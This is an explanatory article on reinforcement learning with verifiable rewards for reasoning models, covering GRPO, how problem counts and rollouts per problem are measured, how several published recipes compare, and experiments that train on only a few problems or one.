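# Distinct verified problems and rollouts per problem in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

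## What are problems, rollouts and outcome checks in this kind of training?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR to produce reasoning models, language models that write out their working before answering.

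The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of an openly released family of models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older practice, takes its reward from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other answer. Each training problem needs only a question and a trusted final answer, so nobody has to write out a worked solution.

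A developer with a fixed budget can collect more problems of this kind or have the model make more attempts at the problems it already has. Papers report both counts, often with overlapping terms, so it helps to follow a single training step first.

### One training step

Suppose the training set contains competition mathematics problems, each with a known numerical answer. The base model, meaning the model before this training starts, has already learned a good deal of mathematics from ordinary text.

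The training program draws a batch of problems from the set. For each problem, the model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, from the first line of working to the final answer. The rollouts for one problem at one training step form a group. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to its probabilities. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, each group has 16 rollouts.

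An outcome check is one scoring of one rollout. For a mathematics problem, the program takes the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box at the end of the text, and compares it with the stored answer. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code against prepared test cases. The check ignores the working, so a rollout that reaches the right number through a bad argument gets the same reward as one with a sound argument. *DeepSeek-R1* also rewards laying out the response in the required format, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops format rewards because they can hinder exploration.

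The program now has a list of ones and zeros and has to turn it into a direction for changing the model. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward of rollout *i*, *n* is the number of rollouts in the group, and *std* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rollout's advantage, *A_i*, is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group average. Older algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a separate network, the critic, to estimate an attempt's expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead of a critic, according to *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a documentation page for the training library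 verl.

Each step ends with the program updating the model's weights. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. A good line of algebra inside a failed attempt therefore becomes less probable too. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. Some recipes also penalize drift away from a reference copy, though Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for another such library, lists that penalty as off by default. The next step draws other problems and samples new rollouts from the updated model.

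### A group of eight with two correct

Take a group of eight rollouts of which two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages follow:

- each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73;
- each incorrect rollout gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The two positive values and the six negative ones cancel out. Since success is the rarer event in this group, each success gets three times the weight of each failure. With one correct rollout out of eight, the lone success would get about +2.65 and the failures −0.38 each. (These figures divide by *n* inside the standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* leaves the divisor unstated, and with *n* − 1 the first pair becomes +1.62 and −0.54.)

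Some people skip the division by the standard deviation, and both libraries let the user turn it off. Hugging Face's manual cites work showing that the division can bias training according to a question's difficulty. This can happen because the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages in those groups. Without the division, the advantages in the example are +0.75 and −0.25.

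If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The reward term for this zero-signal group produces no gradient, so it gives no direction in which to change the weights, even though the model has generated eight rollouts and the program has checked each one. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

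### Counting a whole run

Four numbers describe how a run uses its problems. The set size, *D*, is the number of distinct verified problems in the training set. Each one is a question together with the trusted answer or tests that let a program score attempts at it. Problems per batch, *B_p*, is the number drawn at one step. Group size, *n*, is the number of rollouts for each problem drawn, and *M* is the number of steps.

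Each step produces *B_p* × *n* rollouts. Over the run that makes

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

which is the measure of sampling compute that Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, use for dividing up a training budget. With one check per rollout, *C* is also the number of outcome checks.

*D* does not appear in that formula. It enters when one asks how often the run comes back to the same problem. Over *M* steps the program makes *B_p* × *M* draws, and spreading them evenly over *D* problems gives the reuse factor:

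$$\text{reuse factor} = \frac{B_p \times M}{D}$$

Many papers call this the number of epochs. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) write it as τ and define it by the same relation, in which unique problems times τ equals the total data volume. In one set of *Tulu 3* experiments, for example, 100,000 training episodes over 7,473 prompts came to about 13 epochs.

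Each visit to a problem yields *n* rollouts, so the number of rollouts per problem over the run is the reuse factor times *n*, which equals *C* / *D*.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 problems. At each step, the program draws 100 of them and samples 8 rollouts for each, and it runs for 1,000 steps. The last column shows the same run with only 1,000 problems in the set.

| Quantity | Formula | *D* = 10,000 | *D* = 1,000 |
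|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per step | *B_p* × *n* | 800 | 800 |
| Total rollouts and checks, *C* | *B_p* × *n* × *M* | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Reuse factor | *B_p* × *M* / *D* | 10 | 100 |
| Rollouts per problem | *C* / *D* | 80 | 800 |

The two runs generate the same amount of text and make the same number of checks, so a budget stated only in rollouts, or in hours on a given machine, does not distinguish between them.

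A total of 80 rollouts per problem can come from ten visits with 8 rollouts each or five visits with 16 each. With more visits, the model changes more often between attempts at the same problem, while larger groups give each comparison within a group more evidence. Cheng and colleagues call compute used for more visits sequential and compute used for more rollouts per visit parallel.

In papers, "number of problems" can mean either *D* or *B_p*, which can differ by orders of magnitude. Cheng and colleagues use the phrase for *B_p* when they fix it at 32 in some of their experiments, but the easy training set for those experiments holds about 6,000 problems, nearly two hundred times as many.

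"Batch size" is also ambiguous. In verl it is the number of prompts, which the user multiplies by *n* to get the number of rollouts. In *DeepSeek-R1* a batch of 512 means 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. *DeepSeekMath* gives a batch size of 1,024 and 64 outputs per question but doesn't specify whether the 1,024 refers to questions or outputs, so a step could cover 16 questions with 1,024 outputs in total, or 1,024 questions with 65,536 outputs.

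Even the word "rollout" has different meanings in different papers. *DeepSeek-R1* uses it for a whole phase of generation that yields 8,192 outputs, enough for 16 updates. Symbols vary too. *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues) uses *B* for prompts and *K* for rollouts per prompt.

### The trusted answer and the check are separate costs

People use "evaluation" for both making a verified problem and scoring a rollout. The developer makes each of the *D* problems once and scores each of the *C* rollouts once.

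In mathematics, producing a trusted answer takes far more work than checking an attempt against it. Somebody has to write a problem that is hard enough to be useful, solve it, and make sure that the answer is right and in a form a program can match. The program can then check each new attempt by comparing two short strings, which takes almost no compute.

Programming problems work the same way, though checking an answer takes slightly more computation because the program has to be run. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, to measure OpenAI's Codex model. They drew 200 samples per problem and scored all 32,800 attempts with the same handwritten tests.

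Some new verified problems take very little work to add. Part of the training set in *Tulu 3* consists of instructions with a checkable constraint on the response, and one verification function works for every prompt built on the same constraint template.

Generating the rollouts costs something as well, and in mathematics it usually far exceeds the cost of checking them. Cheng and colleagues treat sampling as the main constraint for this reason, and contrast it with classical reinforcement learning, where the expense lies in interacting with an outside simulator. Write *a* for the price of a trusted answer, *g* for the price of generating a rollout and *c* for the price of checking one. The bill for a run is then roughly

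$$D \times a + C \times (g + c)$$

For mathematics, *c* is close to zero, but not when every candidate needs its own experiment. For example, a chemist looking for a molecule that binds to a certain protein may have no stored answer, so the only way to score a proposal is to make the molecule and measure its binding.

At an invented price of 5 dollars per trusted answer, the 10,000 problems of the run above cost 50,000 dollars, and cutting the set to 1,000 saves 45,000 dollars. If each check were a laboratory measurement at an invented price of 100 dollars, the 800,000 checks would cost 80 million dollars with either set. Reusing a problem avoids paying for a new answer but saves nothing on checks, unless the model generates a candidate that the laboratory has already measured.

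### What the model brings with it

The base model's pretrained prior, meaning the knowledge and tendencies it has before this training, determines which answers it samples and how often, and therefore which rollouts there are to check. The standard measure of this is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct.

Taking exactly *k* samples per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number *N*, count the *c* correct ones (a count here, no longer a price), and compute for each problem

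$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *N* would all be wrong. For the group of eight with two correct, pass@1 is 0.25. For pass@4 there are 70 ways to pick four rollouts from eight, and 15 of them miss both correct ones, which gives 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.75⁴, gives about 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that this kind of estimate is biased.

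Pass@1 measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Pass@*k* with a large *k* is closer to a measure of whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. Training could raise pass@1 by making a rare correct answer common, without changing pass@*k* at large *k*. The label also needs checking against its definition, since a figure caption in Cheng and colleagues' paper uses "pass@16" for the average success rate over 16 attempts. On a problem with two successes in 16 attempts, that average is 0.125, whereas pass@16 in the usual sense is 1.

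The same number of checks can provide very different amounts of training signal, depending on the model's initial success rate. Chen and colleagues print three example problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Suppose a model with those success rates entered GRPO training with groups of eight rollouts. A group contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸, where *p* is the success rate. This probability is about 57 percent for the easy problem, 77 percent for the middle one and 4 percent for the hard one, so about 24 in 25 groups on the hard problem would be zero-signal. Cheng and colleagues accordingly grade their problems by the base model's average accuracy over 16 rollouts, which measures how easily the model earns a reward in training rather than how difficult a person would find the problem.

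Any of these quantities could contribute to a higher score after training: the number of distinct problems, the size of the groups, repeated visits, the total number of checks, or a base model that could already solve most of the problems occasionally. The score alone doesn't show which one drives the gain. Runs range from large ones, such as the 10,400 steps that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a predecessor model trained by reinforcement learning alone, to training on a single example, which Tan and colleagues mention among related work.

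## How many verified problems do published recipes use, and how many attempts does each get?

Six well-documented recipes, published between November 2024 and May 2025, use from about 8,000 to about 129,000 distinct verified problems. In most of them, each problem gets roughly 60 to 170 rollouts over the run. The number of rollouts per problem can be calculated only when the developers publish the batch size, group size and number of steps.

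### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

The supplement to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists the problems behind both R1-Zero and R1, the main model. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 also went through rounds of fine-tuning on written-out examples. Four domains have answers that a program can check:

- mathematics, with 26,000 exam and competition questions and no proofs, since proofs are hard to mark automatically;
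- code, with 17,000 problems from programming contests, each with hidden tests;
- science, with 22,000 multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them in chemistry;
- logic, with 15,000 puzzles, some from the web and some that a program generated.

The supplement's table lists 17,000 code problems, including bug fixes, but the text lists 17,000 contest problems plus 8,000 bug fixes, so the reasoning set holds either 80,000 or 88,000 problems. R1 also trained on 66,000 questions about helpfulness and 12,000 about harmlessness, but reward models scored those, so they don't count as verified problems here.

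Each step of the R1-Zero run used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and DeepSeek puts the full 10,400 steps at 1.6 epochs. The formula for the reuse factor gives a way to test that figure:

$$\frac{32 \times 10{,}400}{1.6} = \frac{332{,}800}{1.6} = 208{,}000 \text{ problems}$$

No combination of the listed sets reaches 208,000 problems. The run would come to 3.8 epochs with 88,000 problems, or 4.2 with 80,000. Adding all 78,000 general questions would bring the total to only 166,000, and R1-Zero's rule-based rewards could not have scored those questions. DeepSeek defines a step as one update. If a step were instead a whole round of 8,192 outputs, the implied set would be sixteen times as large, which would widen the gap.

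R1-Zero may have had a larger problem set than the one listed in the supplement, or DeepSeek may have counted epochs differently. The run generated about 5.3 million rollouts, which is 26 per problem if the set had 208,000 problems and between 61 and 67 if it was the listed set.

R1 had two stages of reinforcement learning. The first used the same 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, but DeepSeek doesn't report the number of steps. The second kept most of those settings and ran for 1,700 steps, or about 870,000 rollouts, and included the general questions only in the last 400 steps.

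DeepSeek also reports that the R1-Zero run took 101,000 GPU hours, which cost 202,000 dollars at an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour. That is about 4 cents per rollout, including the model updates, and roughly 2.30 to 2.50 dollars per listed problem. At the 5 dollars per trusted answer assumed in the earlier example, the answers would have cost at least 400,000 dollars, about twice as much as the computing.

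### Where the answers come from

Most developers avoid this expense by using existing answers. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten open base models on problems from GSM8K and MATH, two older collections of grade-school and competition mathematics. Half of the 29,946 prompts in *Tulu 3* come from the training sets of the same two collections. The other half are the instructions with checkable constraints, which the developers built from an existing fine-tuning set.

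The larger sets draw on more sources. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 129,000 problems collected from MATH, the *Tulu 3* mathematics data, a large public collection called NuminaMath and past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. It also uses some reasoning tasks generated by program. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with parts of a later NuminaMath release, which has 896,000 problems, and adds several smaller sets, including the one behind DeepScaleR, an earlier open recipe for a small model. These sets overlap a good deal, so adding up the counts from different papers would overstate how many verified problems exist.

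*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 17,000 contest problems gathered from the web. A language model rewrote them so that every answer is an integer, which lets a program compare answers without parsing any algebra. In one original problem, the task is to find the smallest possible value of *x*, which is 11 − 2√6. In the rewritten version, the answer is given the form *k* − *m*√*n*, and the task is to find *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19.

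Hu and colleagues excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek also excluded proofs but kept its 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, which have four to eight options. If a model guesses at random among four options, a group of 16 rollouts has a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁶) of containing at least one correct answer, which earns a reward even though it was a guess.

The checking program can also make mistakes. He and colleagues compared several programs for checking mathematics answers. They found that one lost exponents when reading an answer, and that two others, including DeepScaleR's, more often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. He and colleagues chose the open library Math-Verify, which Hu and colleagues also use.

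For code, He and colleagues kept a problem only if its original solution passed all its tests. DeepSeek had no public tests for 7,655 contest problems it collected for R1's early fine-tuning, so it had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove faulty tests and incorrect submissions to pick the tests that catch errors.

### Filtering out problems that are too easy or too hard

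A problem that the model always solves or never solves produces zero-signal groups, so many developers remove such problems before training. The fullest account of how many were lost is by He and colleagues, who first removed duplicates, problems that depended on a figure or a link, and anything that overlapped with the AIME exams they planned to use for testing. This left about 105,000 mathematics problems and 13,700 coding problems.

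They then had each starting model attempt every mathematics problem 16 times and every coding problem 8 times, and dropped the problems on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

| Starting model | Domain | Never solved | Always solved | Kept | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Math | 21.4% | 32.4% | 46.2% | *48,500* |
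| 7 billion parameters | Code | 28% | 24% | 48% | *6,600* |
| 32 billion parameters | Math | 20.7% | 42.0% | 37.3% | *39,200* |
| 32 billion parameters | Code | 17.1% | 45.4% | 37.6% | *5,200* |

More than half of the verified problems were not useful for training either model. The same pool yielded about 44,000 usable problems for the larger model and about 55,000 for the smaller one. The number of usable problems therefore depends on the model as well as the pool, and a developer who moves to a stronger model needs new, harder problems to keep the set the same size.

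The share of mathematics problems never solved hardly changed between the two models, while the share of code problems never solved fell from 28 to 17 percent. This may be because some of the stored mathematics answers are wrong, so a stronger model would do no better on those problems.

Flawed problems can also get through this filter. Human reviewers checked a few hundred of the remaining problems and found some that nobody could properly answer, such as "Which number is greater than 0.7" with no numbers to choose from. The model had still matched the stored answer to these at least once in 16 attempts. He et al. suggest that it had seen similar problems or that the answers were easy to guess. They then had two language models judge every mathematics problem 16 times each and kept those with at least 9 favorable votes out of 32, which removed another 1,000 to 2,000 problems.

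The difficulty filter used about 1.8 million rollouts for each starting model, from sixteen attempts at each of 105,000 problems and eight at each of 13,700. That is 29 percent of the number used to train the 7-billion-parameter model and 41 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one. These rollouts are not included in a count of training rollouts, though each one also needed an outcome check.

The other developers describe their filters without saying how many problems they removed. Hu and colleagues used a language model to estimate each problem's pass rate, then dropped problems whose rate was zero or very high. After 1,100 training steps with the 32-billion-parameter model, they selected about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and trained on those for 100 more steps. Their group size is also 64, and the run had visited each problem about once by then,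 so the success counts could have come from the training rollouts without extra sampling.

Zeng and colleagues used MATH's difficulty levels to make easy, medium and hard sets of roughly 8,000 problems each. They matched the sets to the base models because they found that training fails when the problems are too hard for the model to explore. *Tulu 3* uses the full GSM8K and MATH training sets.

Filtering can continue after training starts. At the beginning of each new stage, He and colleagues dropped the problems the model had solved every time in the previous stage, so their set shrank over the run. *DAPO* does almost all of its filtering during training, discarding zero-signal groups and sampling replacements.

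### The recipes side by side

In the table below, figures in ordinary type come from the papers, and figures in italics are calculated from them. "Undisclosed" means the developers do not give the number.

| Recipe | Date | Starting model | Distinct verified problems | Problems per batch | Group size | Steps | Total rollouts | Rollouts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | Nov 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B after instruction and preference tuning | 14,973 math; 14,973 instruction following | 224 | *1* | *446* | 100,000 | *3* |
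| R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 26,000 math; 17,000 or 25,000 code; 22,000 science; 15,000 logic | 32 | 16 | 10,400 | *5.3 million* | *61–67*, or *26* from the stated epochs |
| R1, *DeepSeek-R1* | Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base after fine-tuning | As above | 32 | 16 | First stage undisclosed; second stage 1,700 | First stage undisclosed; second stage *0.87 million* | Undisclosed |
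| *DAPO* | Mar 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 math | 512 | 16 | Undisclosed | *About 3 million* | *About 170* |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, Hu and colleagues | Mar 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 math and reasoning | 128 | 64 | 1,200 | *9.8 million* | *76* |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues | Mar 2025 | Ten base models, 0.5B to 32B | About 8,000 math | 1,024 | 8 | About 100 | *0.8 million* | *About 100* |
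| Skywork-OR1-7B, He and colleagues | May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | *48,500* math; *6,600* code | 256, then 160 | 16, then 32 | 1,320 | *6.1 million* | *110* |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, He and colleagues | May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | *39,200* math; *5,200* code | 256, then 160 | 16, then 32 | 1,000 | *4.3 million* | *98* |

*Tulu 3* doesn't state a group size, but its developers' count of 13 epochs, mentioned earlier, is correct only if each draw of a prompt yields one rollout. The figure of 3 rollouts per problem is an upper limit, because the developers released checkpoints from before the end of the run. The Skywork counts don't subtract the few problems that language-model judges removed last. The Skywork set also shrank during training, so the problems that remained got more rollouts than average.

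The *DAPO* total is a rough inference. Yu and colleagues report using half as many updates as DeepSeek's own run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which started from the same base model. Hu and colleagues report that their run took a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek's, which suggests that DeepSeek's took 11,000 to 12,000. Half of that is 5,500 to 6,000 updates with 512 rollouts each, or about 3 million rollouts. The number generated was higher, because this total excludes the groups that the training loop discarded before an update.

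A step count means little without the number of rollouts per step. Open-Reasoner-Zero used a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek, but each step covered 128 × 64 = 8,192 rollouts, compared with DeepSeek's 512, so it used 1.6 times as many rollouts in total. Hu and colleagues present the lower step count as a sign of efficiency. Their run was more efficient by number of updates, but it used more attempts and more outcome checks than DeepSeek's.

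### Set size and total rollouts rise together

The training sets in the table range from about 8,000 to 129,000 problems, a factor of 16, and some experiments train on a single problem. Rollouts per problem vary less. Excluding *Tulu 3* and the lower figure for R1-Zero, they range from 61 to about 170, less than a threefold difference.

This happens because developers who use more problems also tend to run more rollouts in total. SimpleRL-Zoo has the smallest set of problems and, apart from Tulu 3, the fewest rollouts for a complete run, while Open-Reasoner-Zero has the most of both. DAPO is a partial exception, with many rollouts for a set of 17,000 problems. Comparing published recipes therefore can't show whether extra problems or extra attempts contribute more to a better model. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that holds one of them fixed.

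Developers differ much more in how they split a problem's attempts across visits. Open-Reasoner-Zero visits each problem about once in its main stage, sampling 64 rollouts. SimpleRL-Zoo visits each problem about 13 times and samples 8 rollouts each time. R1-Zero, on the listed set, makes about four visits with 16 rollouts each. DeepSeek, Yu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues all generate 8,192 rollouts in each round of sampling, but the number of problems per round ranges from 128 to 1,024.

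Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem set matters. When they trained on limited academic datasets such as MATH, performance soon leveled off, while with the 129,000 problems it was still improving when they stopped. The larger set was also more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of problems. Zeng and colleagues got substantial gains on every base model from 8,000 problems, but they trained for only about 100 steps, which may be too short for a plateau to appear.

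### Why the final scores are not comparable

Adding benchmark scores to the table would not show which recipe uses its problems most effectively, because the scores depend too heavily on other things.

Scores also depend on the starting model. Zeng and colleagues trained six of their ten models on the same hard set, with the same number of problems and rollouts and nearly identical settings. Their AIME 2024 scores, averaged over 32 attempts per question, ranged from 4.2 percent for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 27.2 percent for one with 32 billion.

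The algorithm can matter nearly as much. In *DAPO*, Qwen2.5-32B trained with plain GRPO scored 30 percent on the same test. With changes to the clipping rule, the loss, the treatment of overlong answers and the sampling, the same base model reached 50 percent.

Skywork-OR1-32B scores much higher, at 82.2 percent, but its starting model already scored 72.9 percent. DeepSeek made that starting model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning samples, which DeepSeek kept only if the answer was correct. Many outcome checks therefore went into Skywork-OR1-32B before He and colleagues ran their own, and its row in the table excludes these earlier checks.

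Two runs with the same number of rollouts can differ many times over in how much text the model generates, and so in how much compute they use, because limits on response length vary. *Tulu 3* allows responses of up to 2,048 tokens, SimpleRL-Zoo 8,192 and *DAPO* 20,480. The limit for R1-Zero was 32,768 tokens and rose to 65,536 late in the run, when both scores and response lengths jumped.

### Are the sets getting larger?

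Problem set sizes rose and fell over the seven months the table covers. They went from 30,000 in *Tulu 3* to at least 80,000 for R1-Zero, then to 8,000, 17,000 and 129,000 in three papers from the same month, and to about 50,000 after filtering in Skywork-OR1. Total rollouts grew much more clearly, from 100,000 to several million in most of the later recipes. None of these recipes is later than May 2025, so the table doesn't show whether sets have grown since.

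Code was scarcer than mathematics throughout. He and colleagues found few sources of coding problems and judged most of the available ones too easy for current models. Before filtering by difficulty, they had 13,700 coding problems and 105,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek's 8,000 bug fixes are the only problems in the table that come from real software projects. Each consists of a GitHub issue, the faulty code and tests that fail until the model repairs the code. DeepSeek described its training data for this kind of engineering work as very limited and expected the next version to improve as the data grew.

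Most of these figures are unpublished for closed models. In March 2025, Yu and colleagues complained that the technical reports on existing reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, xAI's Grok 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, left out the algorithm and the main training recipe. They made the same complaint about R1, but DeepSeek's supplement has since given problem counts by domain, batch settings and computing costs. The length of R1's first stage is still missing, and the epoch count for R1-Zero doesn't match the number of problems listed.

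## What happens when the training set shrinks to a few problems or one?

Several research groups have tested what extra problems contribute by training the same base model on sets of different sizes, from 8,523 problems down to one. On a small Qwen model that Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics, training on one problem improved performance nearly as much as training on a thousand or more. However, training on one problem used no fewer outcome checks, and on other models it achieved a smaller share of the gain from larger sets.

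### Cutting a set to a sixth

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, started with 8,523 problems from the harder levels of the MATH collection and cut them to 1,389. To choose the problems, they trained a model on the whole set, recorded each problem's reward in every epoch, and compared that record with the average:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1 - \bar r^k)^2}$$

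Here *r_i^k* is the reward for problem *i* in epoch *k*, *r̄^k* is the average over all problems in that epoch, and *K* is the number of epochs. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the required format −0.5, and a badly formatted answer −1.

A problem whose rewards follow the average exactly scores 1. A problem the model always solves scores 0, because the numerator then equals the denominator. A problem it never solves scores below 0 if the average reward stays above 0.25.

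Li, Zou and Liu kept the problems with scores above 0.6. This cutoff removes problems that the model always or never solves, as does the filter that He and colleagues applied before training. It also removes problems that the model learned much earlier or later than average.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on each set. They tested it on AIME 2024, MATH500 (500 held-out MATH problems) and the AMC, another high-school contest.

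| Training set | Problems | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| Full set | 8,523 | 32.5 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| Random subset | 1,389 | 25.8 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Selected subset | 1,389 | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |

The selected subset did as well as the full set. Its 1.1-point lead means little because the AIME and AMC tests have only 30 and 40 questions. The choice of problems made a larger difference, since a random subset of the same size produced only about half of the full set's gain. The paper's training settings don't include the number of steps for each run, so the random subset may also have had fewer rollouts.

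Fine-tuning the same model on small sets of worked solutions helped much less. Li, Zou and Liu tried two such sets, with 817 and 1,000 problems, and got averages of 45.7 and 38.0.

The selection method doesn't reduce the number of trusted answers needed the first time, because scoring the problems requires a training run on all 8,523. It saves work only if someone reuses the selected problems, for example to train another model.

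### One problem against 7,500

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) shrank the training set much further, to as little as one problem, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They drew 1,209 problems at random from the roughly 40,000 in DeepScaleR's set. In separate runs, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on all 1,209, on one, two and four of them, and on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. Their main measure is the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, including the three above.

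Every training step used 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each. A run on a single problem filled the batch with 128 copies of that problem, so each step still produced 1,024 rollouts to check.

One of the most closely studied problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, where pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The untrained model usually gets everything right up to the last step, which is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The cube root is about 12.7, but the stored answer is 12.8.

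The untrained model answered 12.8 in 6.3 percent of 128 attempts. At that rate, about 40 percent of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success, so training has a signal from the first step.

In the table below, the steps are those with the best average score. Figures in italics are calculated at 1,024 checks per step.

| Training set | Distinct problems | Average score | Step | Total checks | Checks per problem |
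|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.6 | – | – | – |
| Wind problem | 1 | 35.0 | 1,540 | *1.58 million* | *1.58 million* |
| A geometry problem | 1 | 35.7 | 2,000 | *2.05 million* | *2.05 million* |
| Both of these | 2 | 36.6 | 1,980 | *2.03 million* | *1.01 million* |
| Both and two others | 4 | 36.0 | 1,880 | *1.93 million* | *481,000* |
| DeepScaleR sample | 1,209 | 35.9 | 1,560 | *1.60 million* | *1,320* |
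| MATH training set | 7,500 | 36.7 | 2,000 | *2.05 million* | *270* |

The trained models all score within 1.7 points of one another. Wang and colleagues found a larger difference when they scored the untrained model in two numerical formats, which gave averages of 17.6 and 19.6. The table therefore doesn't show that training on two problems is better than training on 1,209, or that training on 7,500 is better than training on one.

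Reducing the set from 1,209 problems to one hardly changed the score, but it didn't reduce the number of checks. Judged on MATH500 alone, the run on the wind problem scored highest at step 1,860, after about 1.9 million checks against a single stored answer. The run on 1,209 problems scored highest at step 1,160, after about 1.2 million checks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on one problem doesn't reduce computation and may require more. At the 5 dollars per trusted answer assumed earlier, the only saving is about 6,000 dollars on answers.

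Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. With the geometry problem, its average test score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. When every rollout in a group succeeds, the reward provides no training signal, so it can affect the model only through occasional failures, which get a large negative advantage because they are rare.

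The training setup includes an entropy loss, an extra term that encourages varied output and so makes occasional failures more likely. Without this term, scores improved little after about step 150. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the solved problem restrains the model by penalizing any new style of answering that makes it fail on that problem.

By step 1,860, the model's responses to the wind problem mixed correct working with unreadable text in several languages. Its responses to test questions were still normal.

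### Other models gain less from one problem

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other models, using the same wind problem. The last column below shows the gain from training on that one problem as a share of the gain from training on 1,209 problems, calculated from the averages.

| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems | Share from 1 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
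| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 | *95%* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 | *87%* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 | *65%* |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 | *65%* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 | *59%* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | – | – | 38.2 | *58%* |

Training on one problem comes closest to matching training on the full set on the model that Wang and colleagues used to rank the problems. The percentages for Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct are very rough, because even the full set raised their averages by less than 3 points. Llama's training was also unstable, and nearly all its runs began to get worse before step 200.

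The distilled model, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on long worked solutions, gained 11.7 points from training on the full set and 6.9 points from training on one problem. Scores in the one-problem run began to fall after about 100 steps, while runs with 4 or 16 problems kept improving for longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that such a model needs more problems to keep training stable.

Training on sixteen problems gave about 90 percent or more of the full gain on all three models for which the table includes a result at that set size. By comparison, published recipes use thousands of problems.

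### Evaluations outside the training run

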